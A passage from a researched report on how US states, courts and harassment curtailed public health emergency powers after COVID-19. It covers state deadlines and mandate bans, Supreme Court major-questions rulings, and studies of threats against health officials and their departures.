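| Ohio | 90 days | The legislature, which can also end an emergency after 30 days | New limit in 2021 |
| Arizona, public health emergencies | 30 days | The governor, up to 120 days in total, then the legislature | New limit passed in 2022 |
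| Arkansas, public health emergencies | 60 days | The governor, unless a legislative council objects | The council gained its role in 2021 |
| Tennessee | 45 days | The governor | Cut from 60 days in 2021 |
| Texas | 30 days | The governor | The limit is older |
| Florida | 60 days | The governor | The limit is older |

Idaho's governor could previously renew an emergency declaration every 30 days on his own. The 2021 law doubled the length of a declaration but reduced his power, because he can no longer renew it alone. Tennessee shortened its declarations, but this took little power from the governor, who only has to sign renewals more often.

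## Bans on mandates and on stricter local rules

Under every deadline in the table above, a governor can choose how to respond for at least the first two weeks, but a ban rules out a measure from the start. Even if the governor and every legislator agree that a new epidemic is an emergency and extend the declaration, the measure stays banned until lawmakers change the statute. They may do that quickly, but only if the legislature is in session, and Montana's holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

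Mello told Axios that giving up such tools "without knowing what you're up against is bananas." A supporter of the bans can answer that some measures are wrong no matter how serious the emergency, and that a protection does little good if it lapses when officials most want to override it. This argument is more persuasive against compulsory injections than against mask mandates.

Some legislatures wrote exceptions into their bans, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections*. Oklahoma bars schools from imposing mask rules on unvaccinated students except while a governor's emergency declaration is in force. Arkansas prohibits the state from requiring COVID-19 vaccination, but state-owned medical facilities may require it if a council of legislators approves. In Tennessee, public bodies may require masks only in "severe conditions", which means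 a declared COVID-19 emergency and at least 1,000 new infections per 100,000 residents over 14 days.

The Network for Public Health Law thinks Tennessee's threshold amounts to a complete ban, because the weekly rate passed 1,000 only at the peak of the Omicron wave. But that reasoning compares a 14-day threshold with seven-day figures. If the statute means all new infections over 14 days, two weeks at 500 each would meet the threshold, and earlier waves might have met it too.

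### The analysis in the BMJ

Mello, the Stanford law student David Jiang and researchers at Temple University tried to establish how many of the new laws restrict the measures themselves. They read the text of 65 laws that 24 states adopted between January 2021 and April 2023, all with restrictions that outlast COVID-19. Stanford Health Policy gives these results:

| Restriction | Number of states |
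|---|---|
| New ban on requiring vaccines or proof of vaccination | 4 |
| Ban on mask mandates | 5 |
| Limit on officials' power to close businesses | 7 |
| Limit on officials' power to restrict religious gatherings | 11 |

These numbers may seem low given the publicity about vaccine and mask bans. By May 2022 the Network for Public Health Law had counted 60 laws on vaccines, but that total includes any law on the subject. Many of the bans, such as those in Arizona and Arkansas, covered only COVID-19. A state can appear in more than one row of the table, so the rows do not add up to 27 states. The analysis describes what the statutes allow and does not estimate how often officials would have used the measures.

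The most common restriction exempts worship from limits on gatherings but leaves the general power to close places intact. Before 2021, a Montana governor could probably have closed churches along with comparable businesses. Under House Bill 230, an emergency declaration no longer gives the government authority to limit attendance at religious services. The Network for Public Health Law objects that infections can spread wherever people sit close together for a long time, regardless of why they gathered.

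### Montana's ban on discrimination by vaccination status

Montana's House Bill 702, passed in 2021, treats vaccination much as civil rights law treats race or religion. The bill amended the state's Human Rights Act, making it an "unlawful discriminatory practice" for an employer, a business or a government body to turn people away or treat them worse because of their "vaccination status". It covers every vaccine, not just those against COVID-19. The legislature gave medical privacy as its reason, citing a state supreme court decision that the state constitution protects medical records.

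The argument about checks and balances cannot fully justify this law, because it restricts private employers as well as officials, and a hospital that requires its nurses to be vaccinated is not exercising an emergency power. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Strikes Down Part of Montana Anti-Vax Law* reports that hospitals could not require vaccination or reassign staff who refused it, even during the Delta wave.

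Officials and employers may still recommend a vaccine, and the state's vaccination requirements for schools and day-care centers remain in force. A hospital may ask its employees whether they are vaccinated, treat anyone who declines to answer as unvaccinated, and take reasonable measures to protect patients and staff. Private doctors' offices do not count as health care facilities under the statute, so they lack those options. Nursing homes are exempt whenever compliance would break federal rules or guidance. Anyone who violates the law may face a civil suit or criminal penalties.

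The text of the Montana Legislature's *HB 807* (2025) also prohibits requiring anyone to receive a vaccine that is still in safety trials or allowed only under an emergency use authorization. This clause matters more for a new disease because the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public under such authorizations, and the first vaccines in another pandemic probably would too.

A hospital system, doctors, patients with weakened immune systems and a nurses' union challenged House Bill 702 in federal court. They argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act requires health care employers to protect vulnerable patients and colleagues, which they cannot do without knowing who is vaccinated. In 2022 Judge Donald Molloy agreed and blocked the law in all health care settings.

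The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in October 2024 in *Montana Medical Association v. Knudsen*. Because the plaintiffs wanted to stop the law in every health care setting, they had to show that it could not validly apply in any of them. The disability statute requires only "reasonable" accommodations, and what is reasonable depends on the particular patient or employee. General evidence that vaccines protect people therefore showed only a possible conflict between the two laws.

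The judges did not rule out narrower suits. One of them, Margaret McKeown, thought federal law probably overrides the ban "in some circumstances", according to KTVH's *Federal appeals court panel upholds Montana vaccine discrimination law*. A hospital trying to protect a particular transplant patient might win. But the first case took about three years, so a suit filed during an epidemic might be decided too late to help.

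A Montana governor could not easily suspend the ban in House Bill 702 during an emergency. In 2021 the legislature also forbade the governor to suspend any statute that affects the exercise of constitutional rights. Lawmakers had tied the bill to the constitutional right of privacy, so an opponent of suspension would have a good argument that this restriction covers it.

### Florida's limits on local orders

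Florida's Senate Bill 2006, also from 2021, puts its tightest limits on counties and cities. Their orders last seven days, or at most 42 with extensions. The legislature also wanted local orders to be narrow enough to reduce any infringement on rights "to the greatest extent possible".

The governor may invalidate any local measure before those deadlines if it "unnecessarily restricts" individual rights or liberties, a standard that a governor can easily apply to a measure he dislikes. In May 2021, Governor Ron DeSantis suspended local COVID-19 rules across the state and prohibited new ones (Liu, Waldman and colleagues, 2024, *Preparing for the next pandemic*).

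Much of the authority that Florida's counties lost therefore went to the governor, who can still issue statewide orders. The law might make little difference to the state's response if the governor favoured strict measures. If the governor opposed them, a county with a severe outbreak could keep its own orders in force for six weeks at most, and possibly not at all.

### Idaho's medical freedom law

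Idaho's ban is the broadest of the three. In 2025 lawmakers renamed the Coronavirus Stop Act the Idaho Medical Freedom Act and replaced its references to the coronavirus and its vaccine with "medical intervention", according to the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which rated the bill favourably. The term covers any "medical procedure, treatment, device, drug, injection, medication, or medical action", according to Bloomberg Law's *Idaho Governor Approves Ban on School, Business Vaccine Mandates* (2025).

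The *Idaho Medical Freedom Act* bars businesses from refusing any service or admission to customers because they have or have not had a medical intervention. Employers may not require an intervention unless federal law does or the work involves travel to countries that require it. Schools and colleges may not require one for attendance, employment or entry to a building. According to Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025), the ban also covers government bodies.

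Officials can still recommend vaccines and treatments. It is less clear what else they can do, because "device" could include a mask and "medical action" could include a test. The act applies whether or not an emergency has been declared.

Governor Brad Little vetoed the first version of the bill on March 29, 2025. He objected that schools might be unable to send home children with highly contagious diseases, including measles, according to East Idaho News' *Responding to governor's veto, Idaho Legislature passes new 'medical freedom' bill*. The Senate voted 20 to 14 to override him, short of the two-thirds it needed. Lawmakers then rewrote the provisions on school health protocols but kept the main ban. Little signed the new bill on April 4, the last day of the session, according to Idaho EdNews' *Statehouse roundup, 4.4.25* (2025).

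Idaho's law covers day-care centers, which Montana's ban exempts. A Boise day care and a group of parents sued, arguing that the wording was unconstitutionally vague and prohibited a range of routine practices. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026, according to East Idaho News' *Federal judge upholds Idaho law that bans vaccine, medical treatment requirements* (2026). The law remains in force, and day-care operators must decide for themselves which of their health rules it forbids.

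### Floors, ceilings and the Kansas rule

A state can preempt local health rules in several ways, with very different effects in an epidemic. A floor lets a county be stricter than the state but not more lenient, while a ceiling prevents it from being stricter. *How Preemption Can Lead to Inequity* (Yang and Berg, 2022) also describes a regulatory vacuum, in which the state makes no rule of its own and stops local governments from making one.

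Governors set some of the pandemic's first limits on how strict local rules could be. Mississippi's stay-at-home order forced cities to withdraw stricter rules they had already adopted. When the Texas stay-at-home order expired, Governor Abbott declared that his new order superseded all local ones, and the state's attorney general warned Austin, Dallas and San Antonio to withdraw rules he considered unlawful. These cities lost authority because governors made heavy use of emergency powers, before any legislature reacted against it.

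Legislatures later wrote similar limits into statute. Iowa barred cities and counties from making property owners adopt stricter mask rules than the state's. In Indiana, a local emergency order that is stricter than the governor's, or covers something the governor's does not, needs approval from the county or city's elected legislative body. A county can still be stricter with that approval, so the rule is closer to a local ratification requirement than to a ceiling. The same body must also authorize any court action to enforce a health order, which adds a second vote before officials can compel anyone to comply.

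Ohio restricted what local health boards can do even when the state has no rule. They may quarantine or isolate only people medically diagnosed with the disease and those who have been in direct contact with them, so they cannot issue a blanket order for a whole neighbourhood. Including contacts matters because quarantine is mainly for people who have been exposed but are not yet known to be ill. Axios describes the restriction as a limit on the state health department that applies unless a person has a diagnosis, but the Network for Public Health Law says it applies to local boards and includes the exception for contacts.

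Kansas, by contrast, lets a county issue an order less strict than the governor's, and the county's order then replaces the governor's there. As of May 2022, Moran-McCabe and Baumle knew of no other state with such a rule. If a Kansas governor orders people to wear masks, the order may apply only in counties that would have required masks anyway.

### Uniform rules or local choice

The practical case for uniform rules is that people and businesses operate across county lines. A restaurant chain can follow one rule more easily than twenty, and the public is more likely to know what the rule is. Yang and Berg, who are mostly critical of preemption, accept that it can prevent conflicts between levels of government. Their example is the federal Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, which overrode some state and local rules during the pandemic and helped pharmacists give COVID-19 tests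 and vaccines.

Infections also cross county lines, which supports statewide minimum rules more than limits on how strict counties can be. A county that does too little can endanger its neighbours, but the burden of overly strict rules falls mostly on the county's own residents and the businesses that serve them. That burden can still be serious, and a state legislature may reasonably protect people from it, particularly if an appointed health officer imposed the rules.

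Local choice lets a crowded city respond to an outbreak that has not reached the rest of the state, and lets one county try a measure before others adopt it. Mello and colleagues argue that preemption can "undermine communities' ability to defend themselves in the face of inaction" by the state. According to *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws*, states frequently preempted local rules in the years before COVID-19 without adopting a policy of their own, often at the request of the industries those rules would have affected. Uniformity is a weak reason for preemption in such cases, unless the legislature has decided that having no rule is the best policy.

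Liu and colleagues cite research in which states that preempted more local authority adopted fewer COVID-19 measures at both the state and local level. Preemption may not have caused the difference, since a state government that opposed restrictions had reason both to avoid them and to stop its cities from imposing them. Liu's team also interviewed 27 officials, academics and business people in Florida. Participants described tensions over who had the authority to decide, and proposed a pandemic playbook that would settle each agency's responsibilities beforehand.

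Neither side applies its principle consistently. Montana's legislature invoked state authority to resist federal pandemic orders while taking authority from its own counties. Mello and colleagues count three states that will not enforce federal orders their officials believe unconstitutional, whatever the courts decide, and ask for "a coherent vision of federalism". But Moran-McCabe and Baumle include the Kansas rule in their account of laws that curb health authority, even though it gives counties more choice. Anyone who cites local knowledge to defend stricter county rules has to explain why it matters less when a county wants milder ones.

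### School vaccine requirements in 2026

Even after Idaho's law, not every state with a strong movement against mandates has abandoned childhood vaccination requirements. Florida's campaign to end them for schools was "dead for now" by June 2026 (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*).

The US Constitution does not force states to choose either policy. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination, and *Legal Underpinnings of the Great Vaccine Debate of 2025* notes that courts still regularly uphold vaccine requirements. Totenberg and Hopz (2026) report in *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* that the Court denied a Maine father's request in December 2026 to exempt his son from the state's required vaccines, so parents there cannot avoid the requirements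 by citing religion. Day cares in Boise, by contrast, are not allowed to set their own vaccine requirements.

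## The Supreme Court and federal pandemic measures

State legislatures took health powers away by rewriting statutes, whereas federal agencies lost some of theirs because the US Supreme Court read existing statutes more narrowly than the agencies had. The Court did not hold that Congress itself lacked the power to order the measures, so Congress could restore the lost authority with an ordinary law.

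### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally backed housing for 120 days. It let the ban expire in July, and in September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own ban, which covered all residential property in the country. Violators risked a year in jail and a fine of up to $250,000.

The CDC based its eviction moratorium on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The section's first sentence allows regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or between states. The second lists examples, such as fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary." The CDC reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to other states and that some of them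 would carry the virus.

Landlords' groups sued, and in May 2021 a federal judge ruled for them but suspended the ruling during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court left the suspension in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the moratorium was unlawful but voted to keep the suspension because the moratorium had only a few weeks left and officials could use the time to distribute rental aid. The moratorium expired on July 31. Three days later the CDC imposed a slightly narrower version, and on August 26, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Court voted six to three to let the judge's ruling take effect.

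The majority used the list in the statute's second sentence to interpret the first. It reasoned that fumigation attacks a disease directly, whereas an eviction ban affects its spread only indirectly. The majority added that even if the text were ambiguous, it would expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of such economic and political significance. The moratorium covered at least 80% of the country, including 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The government's lawyers could name no limit on the CDC's power except that the agency must think a measure necessary, and the majority asked whether the CDC could then order free grocery delivery for the sick.

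Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that Congress had added the second sentence to expand the CDC's powers, and quoted one of its drafters in support. He also noted that Congress had extended the CDC's moratorium by a month in a law that named section 361. His best argument was that the section plainly permits quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. But this argument does not identify a limit on the CDC's power, which the majority found missing.

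### One vaccine rule blocked, another upheld

On January 13, 2022, the Court decided two cases about vaccination. One concerned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. A 1970 statute requires OSHA to issue an emergency standard, without the usual public comment, when employees face "grave danger" from harmful "agents" or "new hazards" and the standard is necessary to protect them. In November 2021, OSHA ordered businesses with at least 100 employees to require that workers either be vaccinated or take weekly tests and wear masks. The rule covered 84 million workers.

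The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to block OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). The majority held that OSHA's governing statute covers occupational dangers, while COVID-19 is a risk people also face at home, at school and at sporting events. It said OSHA could still protect researchers who handle the virus, or people in unusually cramped workplaces.

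The dissenters replied that OSHA already regulates fire and faulty wiring, which also endanger people outside work. They cited the agency's estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, but the majority said weighing that benefit was not the Court's job. On the wording alone, the dissenters have the better case, since a virus is a new hazard and the clause does not require a hazard found only at work. The majority could point out that OSHA had issued only nine emergency standards before the pandemic, none as broad. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that in 2020 OSHA's own lawyers had told a court that the statute did not authorize sweeping health standards affecting life outside the workplace.

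The other rule came from the Department of Health and Human Services. It required hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, to have their staff vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions. The department relied partly on its power to set conditions "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) the Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect. Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh, who had voted to block OSHA's rule, cast the deciding votes without writing to explain why. The majority noted that the department had long required infection-control programs and that vaccination requirements are common in health care. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Congress would have specifically authorized a vaccine mandate if it had wanted one, as Howe (2022) reports in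 *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces*.

Thomas had a point about consistency, because "health and safety" is no more specific about vaccines than "grave danger" is. The wording of the two statutes therefore cannot explain the two results, which make more sense as the majority's judgment about what each agency ordinarily does.

### From the pandemic cases to a general rule

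The Court's demand for clear wording in the eviction and OSHA cases came from the major questions doctrine, which predated the pandemic. In 1994 the Court had held that a regulator's power to "modify" telephone companies' duties did not let it abolish a basic one. But *Epilogue* (Cohen, Gluck and colleagues, 2023), an account of the pandemic litigation, describes the doctrine as largely moribund until the eviction case.

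In June 2022 the Court applied the major questions doctrine to a dispute unrelated to COVID-19. The Environmental Protection Agency had claimed authority under a provision of the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources. In *West Virginia v. EPA* six justices considered how the agency had used the provision before, how much power it now claimed and how much was at stake. They required "clear congressional authorization" and found none.

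A year later the Court applied the same test to a law that Congress had written for emergencies. The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the secretary of education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid when he deems it necessary in connection with a war or national emergency. Congress passed the first version after the September 11 attacks, mainly for members of the military. In August 2022 the secretary invoked the act in a plan to cancel up to $10,000 of debt per borrower, or $20,000 for those who had received grants for poorer students. The plan would have cancelled about $430 billion and erased the debts of 20 million people.

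In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the government argued that Congress had deliberately left the power vague so that the education secretary could respond to unforeseen emergencies. Roberts, writing for six justices, answered that the question was who had the authority to act, "not whether something should be done." He wrote that modifying a law means changing it modestly, and that the secretary had in effect written a new one. Earlier waivers had been minor, such as letting borrowers count interrupted public service toward loan forgiveness. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the three dissenters that Congress had given the secretary enough authority. Frost Brown Todd's *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court* quotes her objection that the major questions doctrine "prevents Congress from doing its policy-making job in the way it thinks best."

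The timing of the student loan cancellation plan did not help the government, because the education secretary announced it a few weeks before President Biden said the pandemic was over. The department's lawyers had also concluded in January 2021 that the secretary had no power to cancel the loans, though they later reversed themselves. The Court did not rule on the pause in loan repayments, a much milder form of relief that had begun in March 2020.

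*Nebraska* shows that the doctrine still applies when an agency relies on a statute that uses the word "emergency." The doctrine's effect on the outcome is less clear, because the majority also held, as it had in the eviction case, that the agency lost on an ordinary reading of the text.

The major questions doctrine has since become less secure. Only three of the six justices who rejected the emergency tariffs relied on it, as King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls it "more tenuous" as a result. An agency relying on a broad old statute could still lose, however, because the other three justices ruled against the president without using the doctrine.

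Gorsuch had proposed a stricter limit in the OSHA case. If the 1970 statute gave OSHA the power it claimed, he wrote, Congress had probably violated the nondelegation doctrine by handing over its lawmaking power. On that view, Congress could not fix the problem by passing a broader law. Only Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito joined him. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, six justices rejected a nondelegation challenge to the federal fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, so Gorsuch's position still lacks a majority.

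### Why broad powers are exposed

If an agency has for decades used a broadly worded statute only on small matters and then tries something larger, judges take the lack of earlier uses on that scale as evidence that Congress never granted the power.

| Statute | Earlier use | Pandemic measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, 1944 | Quarantine; a ban on selling small turtles that carried salmonella | Eviction moratorium | Struck down, 6–3 |
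| Medicare and Medicaid law, 1965 | Infection-control conditions for hospitals | Vaccination of health workers | Allowed, 5–4 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | Nine emergency standards, on dangers such as asbestos | Vaccination or testing at large employers | Blocked, 6–3 |
| HEROES Act, 2003 | Minor waivers of student-aid rules | Cancellation of student debt | Struck down, 6–3 |

The Court gave more weight to an agency's regular use of a power than to the age of the statute behind it. It rejected the debt cancellation even though the HEROES Act was only 19 years old when the education secretary used it. It upheld the health workers' rule under an older law, which the Department of Health and Human Services had used for years to set health conditions for hospitals. Gorsuch nevertheless counted age against OSHA, observing that Congress had passed its statute some 50 years before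 the pandemic.

This reasoning penalizes agencies for restraint. The CDC had used section 361 sparingly since 1944, and the Court cited that record against it. Broad wording can also hurt an agency's case, because the fewer limits a statute contains, the more power the agency appears to be claiming. But the majority had reason to be suspicious, since an agency that finds a broad new power in an old law just after Congress has declined to act may be using the emergency to get around Congress.

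### Who won the other pandemic cases

In a 2024 *Health Affairs* study, Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet examined state and federal court decisions from March 2020 to March 2023 in which a challenger won on at least one claim against a COVID-19 order. They found 112 such cases, though most plaintiffs who challenged COVID-19 orders lost, according to Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*. When officials lost, it was usually because the order burdened religion or exceeded the powers a legislature had given them.

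Health Law Blog's *New Study Confirms Public Health Policy and Tools Were Weakened* (2024) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the decisions revealed "profound instability" and departed surprisingly from earlier case law. The researchers chose cases that officials lost, so their sample explains those losses but cannot show how judges treated health orders in general. They accepted some of the scrutiny and thought judges could fairly ask, for example, why three feet of distance was enough in elementary schools when older pupils needed six.

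Other research provides the best evidence of partisan influence. The legal scholar Zalman Rothschild found that religious groups won nearly two-thirds of their cases before Republican appointees, 82.1% before Trump's appointees, and none before Democratic appointees, according to HeraldNet's *During covid, judges' partisan splits become clear*. The Supreme Court upheld California's limits on worship 5–4 in May 2020, but blocked New York's that November, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

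Outside religion, the pattern was weaker and ran in both directions. Eric Posner, who had argued in *The Executive Unbound* that judges defer in emergencies, examined federal rulings up to June 2021 with Kenny Mok in *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*. Governments lost only 13.7% of the cases, according to Posner's summary of the paper. Republican appointees were more likely to rule for gun owners and property owners, and Democratic appointees for plaintiffs who invoked abortion rights. These correlations don't establish that partisanship drove the rulings, because the appointing president's party also predicts a judge's theory of how to read the law. The Supreme Court split by party of appointment in the eviction, OSHA and student-debt cases, but not in the health workers' case or the tariff case.

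### Enforcing the limits or disabling the response

Defenders of the three rulings against the agencies can point out that Congress was active throughout. It passed its own eviction ban and chose not to renew it. It considered more than 80 bills on student loans in one two-year term. In December 2021 a majority of the Senate voted to disapprove OSHA's rule. Defenders can also say that the measures were not hurried responses to a sudden threat, since vaccines had been available for about a year when the Court blocked the OSHA rule.

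Cohen and colleagues think the rulings require Congress either to foresee the exact measure a future emergency will need or to pass a new law during the emergency, and that neither is realistic. They seem too pessimistic about passing new laws, since Congress passed three major relief laws in the pandemic's first month. But relief money is easier to agree on than restrictions, and a faster-spreading disease might require Congress to act in less than a month.

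Their objection is stronger against some of the lower-court decisions. In April 2022 a federal judge struck down the CDC's mask requirement on public transport, relying partly on a search of a database of American English for what "sanitation" meant in 1944. The Supreme Court's reasoning did not require that result, because masks act on transmission far more directly than an eviction ban does. An appeals court later vacated the decision because the dispute had become moot. The Justice Department also sought to have rulings on federal vaccine mandates vacated, with some success, according to Public Health Law Watch's *Spotlights 2023* (2023). Vacating a ruling removes it as a precedent, but a court could still strike down a future CDC mask order.

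### An older trend and a new occasion

The Court was probably moving in this direction before COVID-19. Gorsuch had set out his views on delegation in a 2019 dissent, and Barrett's appointment strengthened the conservative majority in 2020. *West Virginia* arose from a dispute over power plants rather than the pandemic, and in a 2024 case about fishing boats, the Court ended its 40-year-old practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Parmet (2025), in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Public Health Law*, likewise blames the conservative legal movement and an increasingly skeptical judiciary for the field's difficulties.

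Aggressive use of emergency powers still helped determine which ones the Court cut back, and when, because the justices can rule on a statute only if somebody uses it and somebody else sues. The Court also drew on the pandemic cases in later rulings. In *Nebraska*, Roberts borrowed the eviction opinion's phrase "wafer-thin reed" and noted that the debt plan would cost ten times the $50 billion in rental aid at stake in the eviction case.

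The summer of 2021 is the clearest sign that the agencies' own choices affected the Court's rulings. In June, Kavanaugh believed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he voted to leave the eviction moratorium in place because it was about to end. If the CDC had let it lapse, the Court might not have ruled against the agency's use of section 361 before the next epidemic.

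## Threats against health officials and their departures

Court rulings and new statutes changed what health officials could lawfully order, but an order also needs someone willing to sign it and someone willing to enforce it. In *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cain, Hunt and colleagues, 2022), one former official said the county sheriff refused to enforce quarantine and isolation orders because he thought they infringed civil liberties. In *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19* (Burke, Distler and colleagues, 2023), another official realized within about six weeks that the county's lawyers would confirm the official's authority but would not go to court over it.

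Authority can also weaken when the officials who hold it leave or become reluctant to use it. There is good evidence that harassment was common and that many leaders left. The evidence linking harassment to the departures is weaker, and hardly anyone has studied whether the officials who stayed used their authority less.

### How common the harassment was

The most detailed study of the pandemic's first ten months is *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (2022), by Ward, Stone and colleagues. It uses a survey that the National Association of County and City Health Officials sent to 2,430 local health departments between October 2020 and February 2021. Of the 583 departments that replied, 57% reported harassment of their leaders, their staff or the department itself.

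| Form of harassment | Departments whose leaders were targets | All departments affected |
|---|---|---|
| General backlash on social media | 33% | 51% |
| Hostile messages to an individual | 30% | 39% |
| Threats to a person's or family's safety | 9% | 15% |
| Publication of personal details ("doxing") | 7% | 9% |
| Demonstrations at a home or other private place | 2% | 2% |

The 57% therefore covers everything from insults on Facebook to death threats, and the insults were much more common. Only 24% of departments replied, and those with the worst experiences may have been more eager to respond or too busy to do so.

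The rarer incidents could be frightening. Protesters in Santa Cruz broke down the gates of the health officer's residential community and surrounded her house, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2021). In Kansas, an official and her colleague quarantined a group that the official described as difficult. Both their dogs fell ill soon afterwards, and a vet told the colleague that her dog had eaten rat poison.

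Ordinary staff were also harassed and threatened. Healio's *Public health workers face workplace violence that is ‘detrimental’ to mental health* (2022) reports that in an April 2021 survey of 26,174 health workers, 24% said they had been bullied or harassed and 12% had received job-related threats. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

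NACCHO surveyed health departments again in spring 2024. *When Protecting the Public's Health Turns into Threats Against Public Health* (Davis, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that three in ten departments reported harassment in 2023, down from seven in ten for the period from March 2020 to September 2022. Some of that drop is due to the first period being two and a half years long and the second only one. But harassment probably did decline, since most of the orders that people were angry about had ended by 2023.

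A substantial minority of US adults thought harassing or threatening public health officials was justified. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* (Topazian, McGinty and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a nationally representative panel, of whom 1,086 completed the last round. Between November 2020 and the summer of 2021, the share who thought it justified to harass officials for closing businesses rose from 20% to 25%, and the share who thought threats were justified rose from 15% to 21%. The survey found no difference between the parties in 2020, but by the following summer 34% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats thought harassment was justified.

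These figures include people who answered "a moderate amount", and the question did not define harassment, so some respondents may have been thinking only of something like an angry email. Nearly everyone who approved of attacks on health officials in 2020 also approved of attacks on politicians who failed the country. This suggests a general tolerance for abusing people in government as much as a particular hostility to public health.

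### Counting the departures

The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) kept the best-known count of health leaders who left their jobs. They contacted officials in every state, searched public records and news reports, and interviewed hundreds of people. They had found 48 departures by August 2020 (Axios' *At least 48 local public health leaders have quit or been fired* (2020)) and 181 across 38 states by mid-December. By then, one in eight Americans lived in a community that had lost its local health leader (KFF Health News' *Pandemic Backlash Jeopardizes Public Health Powers, Leaders* (2020)). The New York Times later counted more than 500 departures in the pandemic's first 19 months (CIDRAP News' *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*).

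Experts told the reporters that this was the largest exodus of public health leaders in American history. That may be true, but it cannot be confirmed from the count, because nobody keeps a national register of such departures and health officials also leave in ordinary years. *New local health officials* (Kirkland, Westfall and colleagues, 2025) cites better evidence from NACCHO's regular surveys of local departments. The share of department heads who had been in the job for less than two years rose from 21% in 2019 to 30% in 2022.

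Across about 2,500 departments, those percentages amount to roughly 530 new leaders in the two years before the 2019 survey and 750 in the two years before the 2022 survey. At the earlier rate, about 190 leaders would have left in eight or nine months, close to the 181 departures that the reporters found. The reporters surely missed many departures, so their total does not show that turnover was normal. The increase from 21% to 30% is a better measure of how unusual the period was than any list of officials who left.

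Ward and colleagues mention Colorado, Washington and Montana as states that responded to the departures of health leaders by putting several counties under one official. The counties kept their legal powers but shared the official who could use them.

### Why they left

Ward and colleagues started from the reporters' list, added cases of their own and read what they could find about each one. Of the 222 officials who left between March 2020 and January 2021, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 were fired and 24 left in other ways. The sources also described harassment in 36% of the 222 cases.

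For that 36%, Ward and colleagues found only that harassment and departure occurred together, not that one caused the other. They warn against assuming that threats to personal safety drove most of the departures. Of the 30 officials in their files who had received direct threats, 20 stayed. CIDRAP News appears to garble the 36% finding when it reports that a third of health leaders retired, resigned or lost their jobs "because of the threats".

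The files cannot show that threats had little effect, either. Of the 34 officials in the files who came close to leaving but stayed, 32 had been harassed, a far higher proportion than among those who left. But officials who stay in their jobs seldom make the news unless something has gone badly wrong, so the two groups are not comparable. The survey covered causes more directly, and 25 of the 583 departments, about 4%, reported that a leader had resigned, moved or lost the job because of political pressure or conflict over COVID-19.

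Interviews with 12 former local health leaders in Kansas give a fuller picture of motives, though the sample is very small. The state has 100 local health departments, and 51 local health leaders left between March 2020 and August 2021. Cain and colleagues attribute all 51 departures to the pandemic, but 12 of the 44 people on their recruitment list did not meet their criteria, which excluded temporary appointees and people who would have retired anyway. Many of those interviewed had received threats, but most did not report serious fear for their safety. They talked more about exhaustion, 80-hour weeks and a lack of support from county commissioners. Several said the commissioners' support would have been key to persuading them to stay.

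Most Kansas health officers answer to those commissioners, who are elected politicians. One of the twelve explained that boards appointed and dismissed health officers but had no say over an officer's decisions until the legislature let boards overrule them. In Kansas, the legal limits on health officials and the departures reinforced each other, because an officer whose board could cancel any order had less reason to put up with the job.

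Political conflict also pushed out officials who had kept their legal powers. Oxiris Barbot left as New York City's health commissioner after clashing with Mayor Bill de Blasio, who had put the city's hospital system in charge of the response. In Placer County, California, Aimee Sisson resigned the day after the county's supervisors voted to end the local health emergency. A law against threatening officials would not have prevented these disputes with elected superiors.

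Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026), in *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, separate pressure from the public and pressure from politicians more carefully than most. In 50 newspaper articles they found 87 incidents, and they coded 28 resignations as resulting from harassment and 11 dismissals by people in authority. But their search terms covered both harassment and turnover, so their sample was bound to contain many cases involving both. They note that the numbers do not measure how common such cases were.

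Pay and staffing were problems well before 2020. According to KFF Health News, nearly half of public health workers were already planning to retire or leave within five years, most often because of low pay. State and local health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. Kirkland and colleagues report that in 2021, about 30% of health executives gave pay as a reason for leaving, alongside COVID-19, overwork and stress.

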